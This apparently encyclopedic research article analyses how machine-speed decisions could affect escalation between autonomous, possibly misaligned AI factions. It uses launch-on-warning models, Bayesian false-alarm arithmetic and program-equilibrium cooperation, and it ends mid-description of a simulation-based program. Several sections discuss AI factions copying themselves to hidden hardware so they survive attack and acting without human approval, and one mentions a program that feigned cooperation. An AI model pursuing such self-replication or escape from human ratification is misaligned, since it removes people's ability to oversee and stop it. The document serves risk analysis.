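# Compressed decision time in conflicts between fully autonomous AI factions

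## Decision time, attack time and conflict between AI factions

Compressed decision time means that a party to a conflict has less time to decide how to respond to an apparent attack. The subject became urgent with nuclear missiles, which travel between continents in about half an hour. The problem is different when rival groups of AI systems decide and act at machine speed, because strikes need no human approval and people could not follow the exchange fast enough to stop it. No two such groups have fought, so researchers rely on theory, some experiments and the records of other fast systems. They disagree about whether speed makes a first strike more likely.

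An AI faction is a group of AI systems that act together for shared goals without human ratification, a rule that a person must approve a decision before it takes effect. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described an autonomous weapon in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, as one that makes its own decisions on the battlefield about its targets. People still choose to fight the war in which such a weapon is used and can try to call it off, but an AI faction would make those decisions itself.

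Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the political scientist Michael Horowitz uses the closely related idea of strategic stability, in which two sides that both want to avoid war feel no pressure to pre-empt each other, even in a crisis. War can then start only if one side decides that its core interests require it. An unstable crisis can lead to a war that neither side wanted, because each strikes out of fear that the other is about to.

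### How AI factions could arise

One way conflict between AI factions could begin is through misalignment, where an AI system's goals differ from what its makers intended. If several developers each lose control of a powerful system, those systems may well have different goals and interfere with each other. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an early research agenda on extinction risk, raised the possibility of a war between AI systems that leaves no environment in which humanity can survive. It also mentioned that other "peacekeeping" systems might detect the violence and somehow enforce a peace.

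Different goals alone do not cause a war. As long as no system can overpower all the others together, each has something to gain from bargaining. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that most real strategic interactions mix shared and opposed interests. Bargaining could still fail because of timing, since a system that expects a stronger rival to appear next year has a reason to attack this year, even if its odds of winning are poor.

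The military route does not require the AI to be misaligned at the start. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe a scenario in which human operators first steer drone fleets remotely, then hand over almost all control to AI systems that can coordinate tens of millions of machines at once. Governments write their red lines into the software, and leaders who want to look tough in negotiations tighten them. A fleet that detects a crossing attacks immediately, the counterattack crosses a deeper red line on the other side, and the conflict escalates. Reversing the escalation is hard in practice and makes leaders look weak at home.

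Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility to guard against rather than a forecast. Its weakest assumption is probably that governments would let escalation rules run unattended, since Horowitz observes that leaders generally try to avoid limiting their own choices in a conflict. War might weaken that caution. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), persistent fighting makes delay more damaging, which could lead to the use of imperfectly aligned systems in command, logistics and intelligence. The paper also allows for the opposite effect, because a failure in battle can do so much harm that governments prefer to wait for systems they know to be reliable.

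France, China, Britain and the United States have all said they will keep AI out of the key decisions on nuclear weapons. But the US military also established an Autonomous Warfare Command in April 2026, which Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, noted with some alarm in *What happens when war gets automated?* The command is still far from being an autonomous AI faction, because human officers give it orders.

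### The decision window

The decision window is the time between detecting a possible attack and the last moment at which a response still helps. It comes from a subtraction:

*decision window = time until the attack takes effect − time to detect it − time to carry out a response*

In a hypothetical example, a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the warning system takes 3 minutes to recognise it, and the defender needs 7 minutes to carry out its decision. That leaves 20 minutes to decide. If the defender requires human ratification, a person has to wake up, hear the evidence and decide within those 20 minutes. If that takes 25 minutes, the defender must either break that rule or give up on responding in time.

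The amount of thinking that fits into a decision window depends on the reasoner's speed as well as the window's length. For illustration, a reasoner might think 1,000 times faster than a person, though nobody has measured such a ratio for strategic judgement. If detection and response took no time, a 30-minute missile flight would give this reasoner the equivalent of 500 hours of human thought, or about twelve working weeks for an analyst. A network attack that does its damage in one second would give it the equivalent of about 17 minutes. Both figures are upper limits, because detection and response do take time.

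So the fast reasoner under a one-second attack is about as hurried as a head of state under a missile attack. That situation is uncomfortable but familiar to strategists. People who argue about "machine speed" often compare the speed of the attack with the speed of a human, even though the party that has to decide is no longer human.

However, the time needed to detect the network attack and carry out a response must be subtracted before multiplying by the reasoner's speed. If detection and response together take 0.9 seconds, a tenth of a second remains for the decision, which gives the reasoner 100 seconds of thought. If they take 1.1 seconds, the response will come too late however fast the reasoner thinks. The faction then has to prepare its response in advance, build itself to survive the attack, or strike first.

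Faster computing can also lengthen the window itself when detection depends on recognising a pattern in data already at hand. Horowitz makes this point about missile warning, where software that recognises a launch sooner gives the person who must decide extra minutes. Faster computing cannot shorten physical delays, such as the wait for a satellite to come overhead or for a valve to close.

Signal travel time also sets a minimum. Light moves through glass fibre at roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, and the far side of the Earth is about 20,000 kilometres away, so a message takes about 0.1 seconds one way. Real cables bend and pass through switching equipment, which adds to the delay. A question and its answer therefore take at least 0.2 seconds. During a one-second attack, a faction could complete at most five exchanges with a rival on the other side of the planet, however fast either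 side computes. During a 30-minute missile flight, it could complete up to 9,000. Between factions in neighbouring data centres, the signal delay is close to zero.

Thinking faster doesn't make new evidence arrive faster. A reasoner with 17 minutes of thought and one ambiguous sensor reading can examine that reading thoroughly, compare it with every past false alarm on file and work out what each hypothesis predicts, but it still has only one reading. New evidence arrives only as fast as sensors can collect it and cables can carry it. For some questions, such as whether a bomber is loaded, that means waiting for a machine with a camera to fly past.

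### Decision speed and weapon speed

The common name for runaway escalation at machine speed is "flash war", by analogy with the stock-market "flash crash" of May 2010. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that if automated traders could cause a crash in a tightly regulated market, military systems facing hostile counterparts in an unstructured setting could cause a war even faster. An older phrase, "battlefield singularity", describes the underlying condition, in which combat outruns human decision-making. Paul Scharre's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (CNAS, 2018) attributes speculation about this point to Chinese military academics. Scharre expects the shift to take decades.

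Faster decisions do not speed up escalation in every kind of fighting. *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (Ruhl 2022), a report for philanthropic donors, located much of the danger in strategic effects on great-power conflict and nuclear war. One reader replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that the pace of escalation depends on whether it is limited more by the speed of decisions or the speed of weapons. Where decision speed is the main limit, the reader argued, faster decisions mean faster escalation, and flash wars are to be expected. The reader's examples were short-range combat, cyber operations, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and propaganda battles.

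The reader thought nuclear war between distant powers was different. The missiles' flight time sets the defender's deadline, and responding before that deadline helps only if it saves some of the defender's forces or makes retaliation more effective. The reader doubted that it often would. If the attack is limited, the defender does better to delay and protect what it has. If the attack is meant to be crippling, the attacker will have mobilised on a huge scale beforehand, and retaliation is the main option left whether the defender decides early or late. A defender might send its bombers into the air and alert its missile defences. Beyond that, deciding in one minute instead of fifteen gains the defender little and adds the risk of acting on a false alarm. The reader made one exception, for a country that became extremely good at stealth, deception and simultaneous attacks on everything the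 defender would retaliate with.

Ruhl accepted the distinction and agreed that physics limits the speed of war, but he replied that a fast conflict can set off a slow one. For example, two sides might be fighting a cyber war at machine speed when an intrusion accidentally spreads into part of a nuclear command system, and the victim reads it as preparation for a first strike. Missiles would still take half an hour to arrive, but the crisis would already have begun on false premises.

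Both points seem right, and they fit together. The reader's argument depends on the defender's confidence that enough of its forces will survive to retaliate. Horowitz similarly expects states to take dangerous risks with nuclear automation mainly where they doubt their ability to strike back. He also concedes that the separation between conventional and nuclear war weakens where the two share command systems, and Ruhl's scenario depends on that weakness. For AI factions, the counterpart of a hidden submarine would presumably be a working copy on hardware that the rival cannot find. A faction with many such copies could safely wait through a one-second attack, but a rival would know that a faction running in a single known data centre could not.

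### Two hypotheses about speed

On one view, speed forces early action. When a rival can finish an attack in a second, a side that waits for a clearer reading may have nothing left to respond with. Each side can see that the other faces the same choice, which gives both more reason to expect a strike. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how an advanced AI in charge of strategic deterrence could read ambiguous signals as threats that need an immediate response, and escalate faster than people can comprehend. Horowitz sees a similar pressure among states. A government that fears losing a conventional war too quickly to think may adopt launch on warning, which means striking back on sensor evidence before the attack has done its damage, or may give lower commanders launch authority in advance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and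 Dung, 2026) notes that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to launch their own.

The other view is that faster reasoning leaves more time to check. In the same second or half hour, a fast reasoner can test whether the warning is real and what the rival is likely to do next. Horowitz makes a similar argument about people, using Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgement and slow deliberation to argue that earlier detection leaves more time to deliberate. Rendall and colleagues, before turning to the dangers, allow that advanced AI might also misperceive less than people do, help to monitor arms-control agreements and make binding commitments possible. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, explain that some wars between rational parties happen because each side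 holds private information or cannot credibly promise restraint, and that sufficiently capable AI systems might overcome both problems. They add that adopting the tools for doing so could be risky in the early period of rivalry, and that credible commitment and disclosure may run into fundamental limits of computation.

The disagreement depends partly on whether more thought would change the answer. If the available evidence would settle the matter on careful study, 17 minutes is much better than one second. If the evidence is ambiguous, extra thought will barely change the probability of attack, and the defender will still be under pressure to act before the window closes. The answer also depends on the rival, which has been thinking just as fast. An attacker with 500 hours of thought during a missile flight can use them to disguise its intentions, and a defender that knows this will trust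 its own checking less.

The two hypotheses could each hold in a different place. Similarly, Horowitz argues that people tend to trust a new technology too much at first and too little later, so AI in nuclear systems might be dangerous in one period and wrongly neglected in the next. His argument depends on the psychology of human users, and it is unclear how much of it would apply to a faction without human users.

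### Kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence bear on the choice between the hypotheses. Formal models show which assumptions favour waiting or striking, but the modeller supplies the payoffs and probabilities. Laboratory games show real behaviour, but only at small stakes. In simulations, language models run imaginary states, so a mistaken launch destroys nothing. Records from warning systems include real false alarms, such as the Soviet one in 1983, though in that case a human officer assessed the warning before any response. The fifth kind comes from machines that already interact at speed without waiting for people. These include trading programs and, more recently, the AI agents that broke into outside computer systems in 2026, but neither group was fighting a rival faction for survival.

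Almost all of this research therefore applies to AI factions by analogy. Even for states that add AI to their nuclear forces, Horowitz finds too little experience to support a strong empirical claim "or even a weak one". He covers algorithms built for specific tasks and leaves out general-purpose AI. Extending his analysis to AI factions takes two steps, first to general-purpose AI and then to a faction that sets its own goals and answers to nobody.

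## Models of acting on a warning

A party that detects a possible attack can strike back before the attack lands, or wait to see whether it does. Nuclear strategists have argued about that choice since the late 1950s. Their models identify the quantities that determine whether faster reasoning would help an AI faction to wait, but they can't predict what the faction would do, because nobody knows what it would count as a loss.

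### Launch on warning and its alternatives

Many writers use "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" interchangeably. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff did the same during the Cold War, according to the National Security Archive (2019), applying both terms to any launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead.

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, distinguishes launch on warning from launch under attack by the evidence each requires. Under launch on warning, the president acts on a low-confidence assessment, which requires a detection by only one family of sensors, confirmed by the staff at the sensor site. Launch under attack requires confirmation from a second family of sensors. For example, a satellite detects the heat of a missile's engine, and a radar later detects the missile in flight.

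Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology think this distinction makes the policy sound better than it is. In *Launch Under Attack*, published in War on the Rocks, they argue that "launch on warning" is a more accurate name, because neither the satellite nor the radar can detect whether the warhead is armed, and only a detonation would confirm that it is.

Riding out an attack means waiting until it has landed before deciding how to respond. Robert McNamara, US defence secretary in the early 1960s, preferred this. A witness quoted by the National Security Archive recalled him telling a general that the United States would never launch on warning while he held office, even if it had to build 10,000 missiles so that enough would survive. William Odom, a White House military aide, argued in 1979 that warning systems were not good enough to justify a rapid launch.

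The United States kept the option anyway, partly because it was cheaper than building forces that could survive an attack. The Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers* recounts that the Pentagon had planned to shuttle 200 large missiles among 5,000 shelters so that the Soviet Union could not tell which ones to hit. Nevada and Utah refused to host them. The Pentagon put 50 of the missiles into existing silos and adopted launch under attack as an interim measure, which is still in force. An AI faction short of hardware could also be tempted to rely on a fast response.

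### The action threshold

Suppose a defender has reached the last moment of its decision window and must either strike or wait. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real. *C* is the loss from striking on a false alarm, and *D* is the extra loss from waiting when the attack is real. The table also includes *L*, the damage a real attack does whatever the defender decides.

| | The attack is real | The alarm is false |
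|---|---|---|
| Strike now | *L* | *C* |
| Wait | *L + D* | 0 |

The expected loss from striking is *pL + (1 − p)C*, and the expected loss from waiting is *p(L + D)*. The unavoidable damage *L* appears in both and cancels. Striking has the lower expected loss when *pD* is greater than *(1 − p)C*, which rearranges to:

*p > C / (C + D)*

The fraction on the right is the action threshold. If a mistaken strike causes a loss of 60 units and waiting through a real attack causes an extra loss of 40, the threshold is 60/100, or 0.60. If backup copies or hidden forces survive a first strike, waiting might cause an extra loss of only 5 units, which would raise the threshold to 60/65, or about 0.92.

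Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, obtained an equivalent fraction in 1960 and called it the "critical risk". In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) warned that if American forces were very vulnerable, the Soviet threshold could fall so low that an attack might look rational even on the ambiguous signals that any warning system occasionally produces. He proposed putting American weapons on submarines, on aircraft already in the air and on mobile launchers. This would make the Soviet Union less hasty, because a strike could no longer disarm the United States.

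A side's threshold depends on its rival's forces as well as its own. In Ellsberg's model, when the rival's forces become harder to destroy, striking first becomes less attractive, which raises *C* and lowers *D* by the same amount. If *C* rises from 60 to 80 and *D* falls from 40 to 20, the threshold rises from 0.60 to 0.80, even though the defender has done nothing to protect itself.

Ellsberg gave fixed, unprotected missiles in Europe as an example of a bad weapons purchase. They would threaten the Soviet Union but could easily be lost to a surprise attack, so they would lower both sides' threshold for striking first. An AI faction would create a similar problem by concentrating a powerful attack capability in one exposed data centre.

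On this model, an advantage in striking first causes a war only if war also seems likely enough to push *p* over the threshold. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, goes further and analyses games that remain completely stable even though each side would gain from going first. He concludes that strategists focused too narrowly on first-strike advantages, when stability depends on how several factors interact.

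The formula also applies only at the last moment. Before then, such as with 20 minutes left, a defender can wait for better evidence and still strike later, so it should demand more certainty than the formula suggests unless the delay itself does harm.

Different actions also have different thresholds. Bombers can take off on a weak warning and turn back, but no one can recall a ballistic missile. Planners noticed this around 1960, when they questioned, in a study for the US National Security Council, whether the country should ever launch missiles solely on information from a warning system. If a precaution loses 1 unit when the alarm is false and saves 40 when it is real, its threshold is 1/41, or about 2.4%. An AI faction could cut its network connections or start another copy of itself at a probability far too low to justify an attack. But a rival may see some of these precautions and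 mistake them for preparations to strike.

The derivation treats *p* as given, but defenders of launch on warning object that the policy itself makes an attack less likely. Harold Brown, later US defence secretary, argued in 1970 that it could make an attack on American missile fields "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. A Reagan administration directive said that the United States should not rely irrevocably on launch on warning but should leave Soviet planners unsure whether it would launch. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, a reply to Montoya and Kemp, makes the same case for uncertainty today.

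Montoya and Kemp argued that a policy of launching on warning adds very little deterrence. They reasoned that the United States would retaliate against a genuine attack anyway, so the policy makes a launch more likely only when the alarm is false. They simulated Russian attacks on 400 American missile silos, assuming that every Russian weapon worked perfectly. About 205 missiles survived an attack with one warhead per silo, and about 102 survived an attack with every Russian ballistic missile.

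By their estimate, 300 of the 400 missiles would originally have been aimed at Russian nuclear forces, which Russia would already have used in the all-out attack. That leaves 102 missiles to do what the original plan assigned to 100. In the formula, *D* is close to zero and the threshold is close to 1.

Their argument seems strong for present forces, but it depends on the survival estimate. According to the reply, precision conventional weapons could also threaten the silos, and a much larger Russian arsenal would change the calculation. Surviving missiles are also useless without someone to order their launch. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020), a former missile launch officer, therefore pairs abolishing launch on warning with a command system that can still function after an attack.

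### How much a warning proves

A defender with an action threshold still has to estimate *p*. Bayes' rule gives an estimate by combining the probability of an attack before the warning (the prior) with how often the sensor is right. For example, the prior might be 1 in 10,000 for some fixed period, with a sensor that detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 periods without an attack.

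Out of 10 million such periods, 1,000 contain an attack, and the sensor catches 990 of them. The other 9,999,000 periods produce 9,999 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore 990 out of 10,989, or 9%. Although the sensor is right 99.9% of the time when there is no attack, attacks are so rare that false alarms outnumber them about ten to one.

At 9%, a defender with either of the thresholds above should wait. A defender should strike at that level only if waiting through a real attack would be more than ten times as bad as a mistaken strike. A faction that expected to be wiped out might judge that it would be.

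A second, independent sensor of the same quality confirms 980 of the 990 real attacks and only about 10 of the 9,999 false alarms. The probability that an attack reported by both sensors is real therefore rises to 99%, which is above both thresholds.

However, the gain depends heavily on the two sensors' false alarms being independent. Suppose that one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms comes from a fault that also sets off the second. About 1,000 false alarms then pass both sensors, along with the 980 real attacks, and the probability that an attack is real drops to 49%. If every false alarm had a shared cause, the probability would fall back to about 9%.

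Marsh's estimates for the American system show how much this assumption matters. The North American warning command recorded six serious false alarms over the years studied, which Marsh took as about one a year. Under launch on warning, a single serious false alarm could lead to war if it lasted long enough to convince the president. Under launch under attack, two would have to overlap for at least three minutes. Marsh treated the alarms as independent and calculated that the average wait for such an overlap would be at least 19,467 years.

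If one false alarm in ten affected both sensor families at once, the wait would be about ten years. Montoya and Kemp mention that in 1979 a training tape fed a simulated Soviet attack into the American warning system, including the data needed to confirm it. An AI faction that runs the same model on all its sensor feeds could have the same weakness, because an input that causes an error in one copy will probably cause the same error in the others.

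A crisis also reduces the evidence needed to act, by raising the prior probability of attack. If the prior is 1 in 100, one alarm from the original sensor implies a 0.91 probability of attack, which is well above the 0.60 threshold and just below the 0.92 threshold. A sensor fault that a defender would normally dismiss could therefore start a war during a crisis, even though the sensor is as reliable as before.

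Machine speed also makes false alarms more frequent, because a fast system can check for attack far more often than a person can. Ten checks a second amount to about 315 million a year. If the faction can tolerate one false alarm a year, the false-alarm rate per check must be no higher than about 3 in a billion. At the earlier rate of 1 in 1,000, a false alarm would occur every 100 seconds on average. Requiring two independent sensors to agree would reduce this to about one every 28 hours. Requiring three to agree would reduce it to about one every three years.

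These figures overstate the burden because they assume that the checks are independent. Readings a tenth of a second apart usually capture the same scene with the same sensor fault, so a five-minute malfunction should count as one false alarm, not 3,000. If readings were effectively independent only every ten minutes, the permitted rate would be about 19 in a million, still over 50 times stricter than 1 in 1,000. Tightening the alarm criterion to exclude more false signals will also generally make the system miss more real ones.

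### When to stop collecting evidence

So far the defender has taken one reading and then decided. In practice it can take another reading before deciding. During the Second World War the statistician Abraham Wald developed sequential testing, the theory of when to stop taking readings.

In this method, the decision-maker multiplies the odds of attack by a likelihood ratio after each new reading. The ratio is the probability of that reading if an attack is under way divided by its probability if there is none. The decision-maker sets an upper and a lower limit in advance. It acts if the odds rise above the upper limit, stands down if they fall below the lower one, and otherwise collects another reading. For given error rates, and with independent readings, no other test decides between two simple hypotheses with fewer readings on average.

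Wald's basic test has no deadline, but a decision about how to respond to a possible attack does. As the deadline approaches, another reading becomes less valuable, so the two limits should move towards each other until they meet at the action threshold at the last moment.

Suppose the prior is again 1 in 10,000 and each reading that points to an attack doubles the odds. Reaching a probability of 0.60, or odds of 1.5 to 1, takes 14 such readings in a row, and reaching 0.92 takes 17. If a reading arrives every ten seconds, the more cautious defender needs about half a minute longer. A missile flight allows that delay, but in a one-second network attack neither defender gets a new reading.

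A careful analysis might find details in a reading that a quick one misses, so that each reading quadruples the odds instead of doubling them. Seven readings would then provide as much evidence as 14 analyzed quickly. But no analysis can extract more information about an attack than the reading contains, so even the fastest reasoner eventually has to wait for the next one.

In missile warning, the wait comes from requiring a second type of sensor to confirm the first. In Marsh's reconstruction of the 1985 system, the second type, radar, detected a missile three to seven minutes after the first, depending on its trajectory, because the missile had to climb into the radar's view. For an intercontinental missile, the president would still have had at least 14 minutes. For a missile fired from a submarine near the coast, the second detection could come as late as two and a half minutes before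 impact. A launch order took at least three minutes to carry out, so waiting for the second detection in that case in effect meant riding out the attack.

The passage of time can be evidence of a false alarm. Marsh notes that if a warning system predicts an impact in ten minutes and fifteen minutes pass without one, there was probably no launch. A defender that rides out an attack postpones its choice until it has the most decisive evidence available, which is whether the impact occurs. AI factions might not get such clear evidence. A network intrusion has no predicted moment of impact, and an attacker can leave hidden code in place for months, so fifteen minutes without visible damage is much weaker evidence that no attack has happened.

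Marsh describes a model by Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey that connects these delays to the risk of war. It treats false alarms as jobs in a queue and assumes that war follows if an alarm is not resolved within the decision window. The model's structure is still useful, although Marsh criticised Sennott and Crissey for counting routine evaluation conferences as false alarms, which inflated their estimates.

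Suppose the time needed to resolve a false alarm follows an exponential distribution, a standard choice in queueing theory, with an average of five minutes. About 2% of false alarms would outlast a 20-minute window, and 37% would outlast a five-minute one. If reasoning takes one minute of the average and waiting for data takes the other four, instant reasoning would reduce the average only to four minutes, and 29% of false alarms would still outlast the five-minute window. That improvement is worthwhile, but far smaller than the gain from restoring the 20-minute window.

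### When each side watches the other's alert

Unlike most sensors, a rival changes what it measures, because it and the defender watch each other's preparations. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found nuclear strategy, called the result the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, because each side's fear gives the other a real reason to be afraid. Ellsberg suggested that this interaction matters most when both sides' thresholds are low.

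In a simple model of two such sides, each starts a crisis believing there is a 1% chance that the other will attack. Whenever one side sees the other raise its alert, it triples its estimate of the odds that the other will attack and raises its own alert. After one exchange, each side's estimate is about 3%. After three it is 21%, and after four it is 45%. The fifth exchange brings it to 71%, above the 60% threshold, although neither side ever intended to attack. If the thresholds were 92%, it would take seven exchanges to cross them.

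How each side interprets the other's alert determines the direction of each step, and speed determines how many steps occur before something else intervenes. Two governments that respond once a day would take five days to complete five exchanges, long enough for one of them to see a satellite photograph, hear from an ambassador or notice a quiet border, and decide to stop. AI factions on opposite sides of the planet, with a signal delay of 0.2 seconds per round trip, could complete five exchanges in one second, which is too fast for much outside evidence to reach them.

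By the same arithmetic, if each side stands down a little and the other treats this as reassuring, a fast exchange calms the crisis just as quickly. Speed is therefore dangerous in this model only if the sides already interpret each other's actions in a way that leads to escalation.

Better reasoning could correct that interpretation. A side that has just raised its own alert should expect its rival to do the same, whether the rival is aggressive or peaceful but frightened. The rival's response should therefore hardly change the side's estimate of how likely the rival is to be aggressive. A reasoner with time to work this out would avoid the worst of the spiral, which supports the view that faster thinking makes factions safer.

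Even so, the odds should probably rise a little, because a frightened rival is somewhat more likely to strike. Small errors also accumulate quickly when exchanges are fast. If each exchange multiplies the odds by 1.1, the sides pass the 0.60 threshold after 53 exchanges, which takes more than seven weeks at one exchange a day but 11 seconds at five a second. People can tolerate a slight bias because other evidence corrects it. Factions that interact this fast would need either much less bias or a rule to pause until outside evidence arrives.

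An older model, by Bernard Bereanu, leaves out interpretation. As Marsh explains, it treats the American and Soviet warning and launch systems as one interlocked machine, in which a false alarm on one side triggers a launch, and the other side's sensors detect that launch and trigger another. Marsh replied that the real system was not automatic, because people had to decide whether to launch after a warning. An AI faction has no human ratification, but unlike the machine in Bereanu's model, it could still assess the warning before acting. The danger would come from rules that let it skip that assessment.

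### Survivability as a source of time

A defender can gain time without faster sensors or reasoning by making the attack less damaging. If waiting does little harm, the end of the decision window matters little, and the defender can keep collecting evidence after the attack lands. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, recommended forces that could survive an attack because they would not have to be launched as soon as a warning came.

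By the same logic, Horowitz expects states to take risks with nuclear automation mainly when they doubt their ability to strike back. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he suggests that this may explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear functions, while Russia, which sees itself as weaker in conventional forces, has explored uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted to take such risks. These predictions are based on a few cases, and Horowitz calls the matter an empirical question that the coming years will help answer.

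AI might also weaken the confidence his argument depends on. Drones and networked sensors could follow mobile missile launchers, and underwater sensors might detect submarines as they pass through narrow seas. Horowitz doubts that this will soon make a disarming strike practical. An attacker must track all the launchers at once and hit them before they move. But a state that wrongly believes it is vulnerable could still lower its threshold for acting on a warning.

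AI factions could be much better placed than any state to survive an attack, provided that the risks to their backups were independent. A missile submarine costs billions of dollars, whereas an AI system can copy its own files. If a faction had ten backups and each had an independent 50% chance of destruction, at least one would survive 99.9% of the time. The faction could then set a very high threshold for acting on a warning and would have little need to hurry.

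Identical copies, however, share the same flaws. If there were a 20% chance that the rival had found one attack that worked on every copy, the chance that at least one survived would be about 80%, and adding another hundred would barely raise it. Copies would be safer if they ran on different hardware and behind different defences, with some kept offline. But they would also be slower to coordinate, so Blair's point about command would apply again.

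A stored copy cannot retaliate or pursue the faction's goals without computers to run on. If the faction cares mainly about its data centres, factories or influence, losing them is most of the harm, and *D* stays high even if many copies survive in storage. *D* would stay low for a faction that cared chiefly about some copy continuing to exist, or one that could quickly regain computing power. The argument from second-strike forces therefore applies only to the extent that surviving copies can still act after an attack.

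The period before a faction's backups are ready could be the most dangerous. Once it had spread to many hidden sites, the faction would be less hasty, but a rival that sees this about to happen may decide to attack while a single strike would still work.

Secure forces may also make smaller conflicts more likely. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) presents a model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons greatly reduces the probability of conventional war, presumably because both sides avoid a small fight that could set off a nuclear one. If the same holds for AI factions, those with safe backups might probe and sabotage each other more freely. Warning systems would then have to interpret more ambiguous signals, though each side could more safely wait for them to become clear.

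Hidden copies restrain a rival only if it believes they exist. The United States can show its submarines in port and then conceal them at sea. A faction that announces a hundred secret backups gives its rival no comparable evidence, since a faction with none would have good reason to announce the same thing.

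## Models of checking a rival's intentions before acting

An AI faction can estimate how likely an attack is by studying its own sensor readings and how its rival makes decisions. Thinking longer about a single reading adds little, but a rival's code may determine exactly what the rival will do, and a faction can work that out without new data. If fast reasoning makes factions safer at all, it should do so when they check a rival's intentions this way. The check must still finish within the decision window, and its result must remain true afterwards.

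### Programs that read each other

Theorists usually study this problem through the prisoner's dilemma. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a simple version in Daniel Filan's AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). Each of two players either takes $1 or gives the other $3. Each ends up with $3 if both give and $1 if both take. But a player does $1 better by taking, whatever the other does, so both take. For AI factions, giving ("cooperating") stands for holding fire, and taking ("defecting") stands for striking first.

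The prisoner's dilemma is a harder case than a false alarm because a faction would gain from attacking even a peaceful rival. In a false alarm, the faction would lose by attacking a peaceful rival, so it only has to find out that the rival is peaceful. In the prisoner's dilemma, it also needs a reason not to attack.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In Tennenholtz's example, a program compares the two texts, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets $3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the first player gets at most $1. The players can therefore cooperate without trusting each other or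 expecting to meet again. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, credit the basic idea to a 1988 paper by J. V. Howard.

Tennenholtz's set-up avoids two difficulties that AI factions would face. The programs contain no loops, so they always finish. A shared computer runs both, so neither player can show one program and run another.

Comparing program texts is also fragile. Andrew Critch pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a comment to one copy makes the two programs defect on each other, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. Factions running the same released model might match exactly, but those from different developers would not.

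Programmers have tried looser text checks in tournaments. Filan entered one that capped program length and disqualified programs that took too long to run. Many entrants searched the opponent's code for a passage that promised cooperation. Oesterheld recalls an earlier tournament, in about 2014, whose winner apparently contained the words other programs were looking for but defected anyway. A faction with little time to check a rival's code could be fooled in the same way.

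Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure while the others tried to punish it. Such outcomes can be lopsided. In Oesterheld's game, one player might cooperate 60% of the time while the other always cooperates. The first then averages $3.40 and the second $1.80, and the second accepts this because it would otherwise get $1. Reading each other's code can therefore make peace stable, but it doesn't determine who gets the better terms.

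### Proving that a rival will cooperate

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) uses mathematical proof instead of comparing program texts. Its program searches for a proof that its rival will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Extra spaces and comments no longer matter, because they don't change what anyone can prove about the program.

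When two copies meet, the search looks hopelessly circular, since each program's choice depends on a proof about the other's. A result in logic called Löb's theorem breaks the circle. It applies when a formal system can prove that "if a proof of *P* exists, then *P* is true". In that case, the theorem guarantees that the system can also prove *P* itself. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out how this applies to two copies:

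1. Let *P* be the statement "this program cooperates with its copy".
2. The program cooperates whenever it finds a proof of *P*. The formal system can therefore prove that a proof of *P* would make *P* true.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove *P*.
4. Both copies find the proof, and both cooperate.

The original argument assumed unlimited time to search. Critch showed that it still works when each program considers only proofs up to a fixed length, provided both limits are high enough. The argument also doesn't require certainty about the rival's action. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) describe programs that each prove only that the other will cooperate with probability at least *q*, and then cooperate with probability *q* themselves. They then both cooperate at least *2q − 1* of the time, which is 98% when *q* is 0.99.

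The simplest search for a proof is slow because it goes through every possible string of symbols in alphabetical order and checks whether each one is a proof. With 50 symbols, there are about 10^17 strings of ten characters, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about three years for those alone. A useful proof would be far longer than ten characters.

Critch and colleagues reply that the programs can search for proofs in any order. If both programs try the right proof first, they finish in a tiny fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary computer could run such a pair with a smarter search, but list this as an open problem. Proof could therefore be fast enough for AI factions if each had studied the other's design before the crisis. A faction that first saw its rival's code during a one-second attack would probably run out of time.

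### Simulating a rival against the clock

A program can avoid proofs altogether by running its rival's code to see what it does. The obvious version runs the rival and copies its choice, but two such programs would call each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a small element of chance:

1. With a small probability *e*, cooperate without looking at the rival.
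2. Otherwise, run the rival's program as it would play against this one.
3. Copy whatever it does.

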